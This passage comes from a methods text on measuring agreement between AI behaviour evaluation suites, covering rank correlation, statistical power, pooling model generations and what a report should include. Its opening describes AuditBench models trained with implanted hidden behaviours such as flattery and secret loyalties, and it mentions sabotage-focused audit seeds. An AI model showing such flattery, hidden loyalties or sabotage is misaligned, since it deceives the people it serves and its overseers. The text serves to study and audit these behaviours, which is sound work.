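Researchers can also build a panel with known answers by training models to misbehave. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and secret loyalties, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used four training methods for each behavior, which made 56 models. Their automated tests confirmed that every model showed its behavior more often than the original did.

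These models are better for checking one suite than for correlating two. A flattery suite should rank the four flattery models at the bottom. If each behavior is treated as one unit, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 14, or 7%. It would be 1 in 367,290 if all 56 models were independent, but the four share a behavior and all 56 share a base model.

A rank correlation can be low even when two flattery suites both single out those four models. If both suites put the four last but ordered the other 52 at random, their rho would be only about 0.20, because most of the ranking would consist of models with nothing for either suite to detect.

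The implanted behaviors also have to match what the suite tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that most of Petri's original seeds are about sabotage, which overlaps little with their list of implanted behaviors. Their auditing agent found behaviors implanted through synthetic documents much more easily than those implanted through example conversations, so a suite that detects implanted behaviors may still miss ones that arise in ordinary training. The models are free to download, but testing them costs as much per transcript as testing any other model of that size.

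### Combining panels from different generations

An analyst can also gain models by waiting. If the same two suites are run on a new panel each year, the analyst can calculate rho separately for each panel, convert each value to z and average the results. If the true rho is 0.7, power is 41% with one panel of eight models, 69% with two panels and 85% with three, provided the models are unrelated.

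Ranking all the generations together would be misleading. Suppose scores on the two suites are uncorrelated within each generation, but the newer models score two standard deviations higher on both. The pooled correlation would be about 0.5, just because developers improved on two separate things.

Averaging separate results avoids that problem but can still count the same evidence twice. If the first panel has eight models and the second has ten, six of which were also in the first, the two panels contain 12 different models, not 18. If both panels use the same scenarios, they also share any luck in how those scenarios were chosen, so they can't show that the agreement would hold on new ones. An analyst who uses last year's result as a prior and also includes last year's models in the data counts those models twice.

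*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* repeated its analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and its findings held in both groups. This tests whether the findings depend on the models' age, although the paper used the same benchmarks for both groups.

### What to report

A report on rank agreement needs only a few lines to let readers judge the result. It should give:

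- the exact version and developer of each model, and the test dates
- the number of flags and scenarios for each model on each suite
- the rules for ties and refusals
- the coefficient, and whether the analyst chose it in advance
- the null hypothesis and how the analyst tested it
- the interval, and whether it allows for new scenarios, new models or both
- the reliability of each suite, with its own interval
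- the range of the coefficient when one model, or one developer, is left out
- the number of comparisons tried, including unpublished ones
- the smallest agreement that the study had an 80% chance of detecting

For the eight-model example, with an invented date and the three developers supposed earlier, the report could read:

> In the first week of September 2026, two suites each tested eight models on 100 scenarios. Models A to C came from one developer, D and E from a second, and F to H from a third. For A to H in order, the judge flagged 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 14 transcripts on suite 1, and 2, 0, 1, 5, 3, 9, 4 and 7 on suite 2. No models tied or refused; the analysis plan specified tau-b for ties and a separate count of refusals. The suites put 22 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order (tau = 0.57; p = 0.06 in an exact two-sided permutation test against unrelated rankings). The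 analytic 95% interval for other models of this kind is 0.002 to 0.86, which is probably too narrow because some models share a developer. The suites' reliabilities were about 0.72 (0.36 to 0.93) and 0.60 (0.09 to 0.90). Leaving out one model at a time gave a tau between 0.52 and 0.62, and leaving out one developer at a time gave a tau between 0.20 and 0.47. The analysts chose tau in advance, also calculated rho (0.76, p = 0.04), and made no other comparisons. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true tau of about 0.73 or higher. The two orders are more alike than unrelated rankings would usually be, but eight models are too few to show whether one suite could replace the other.
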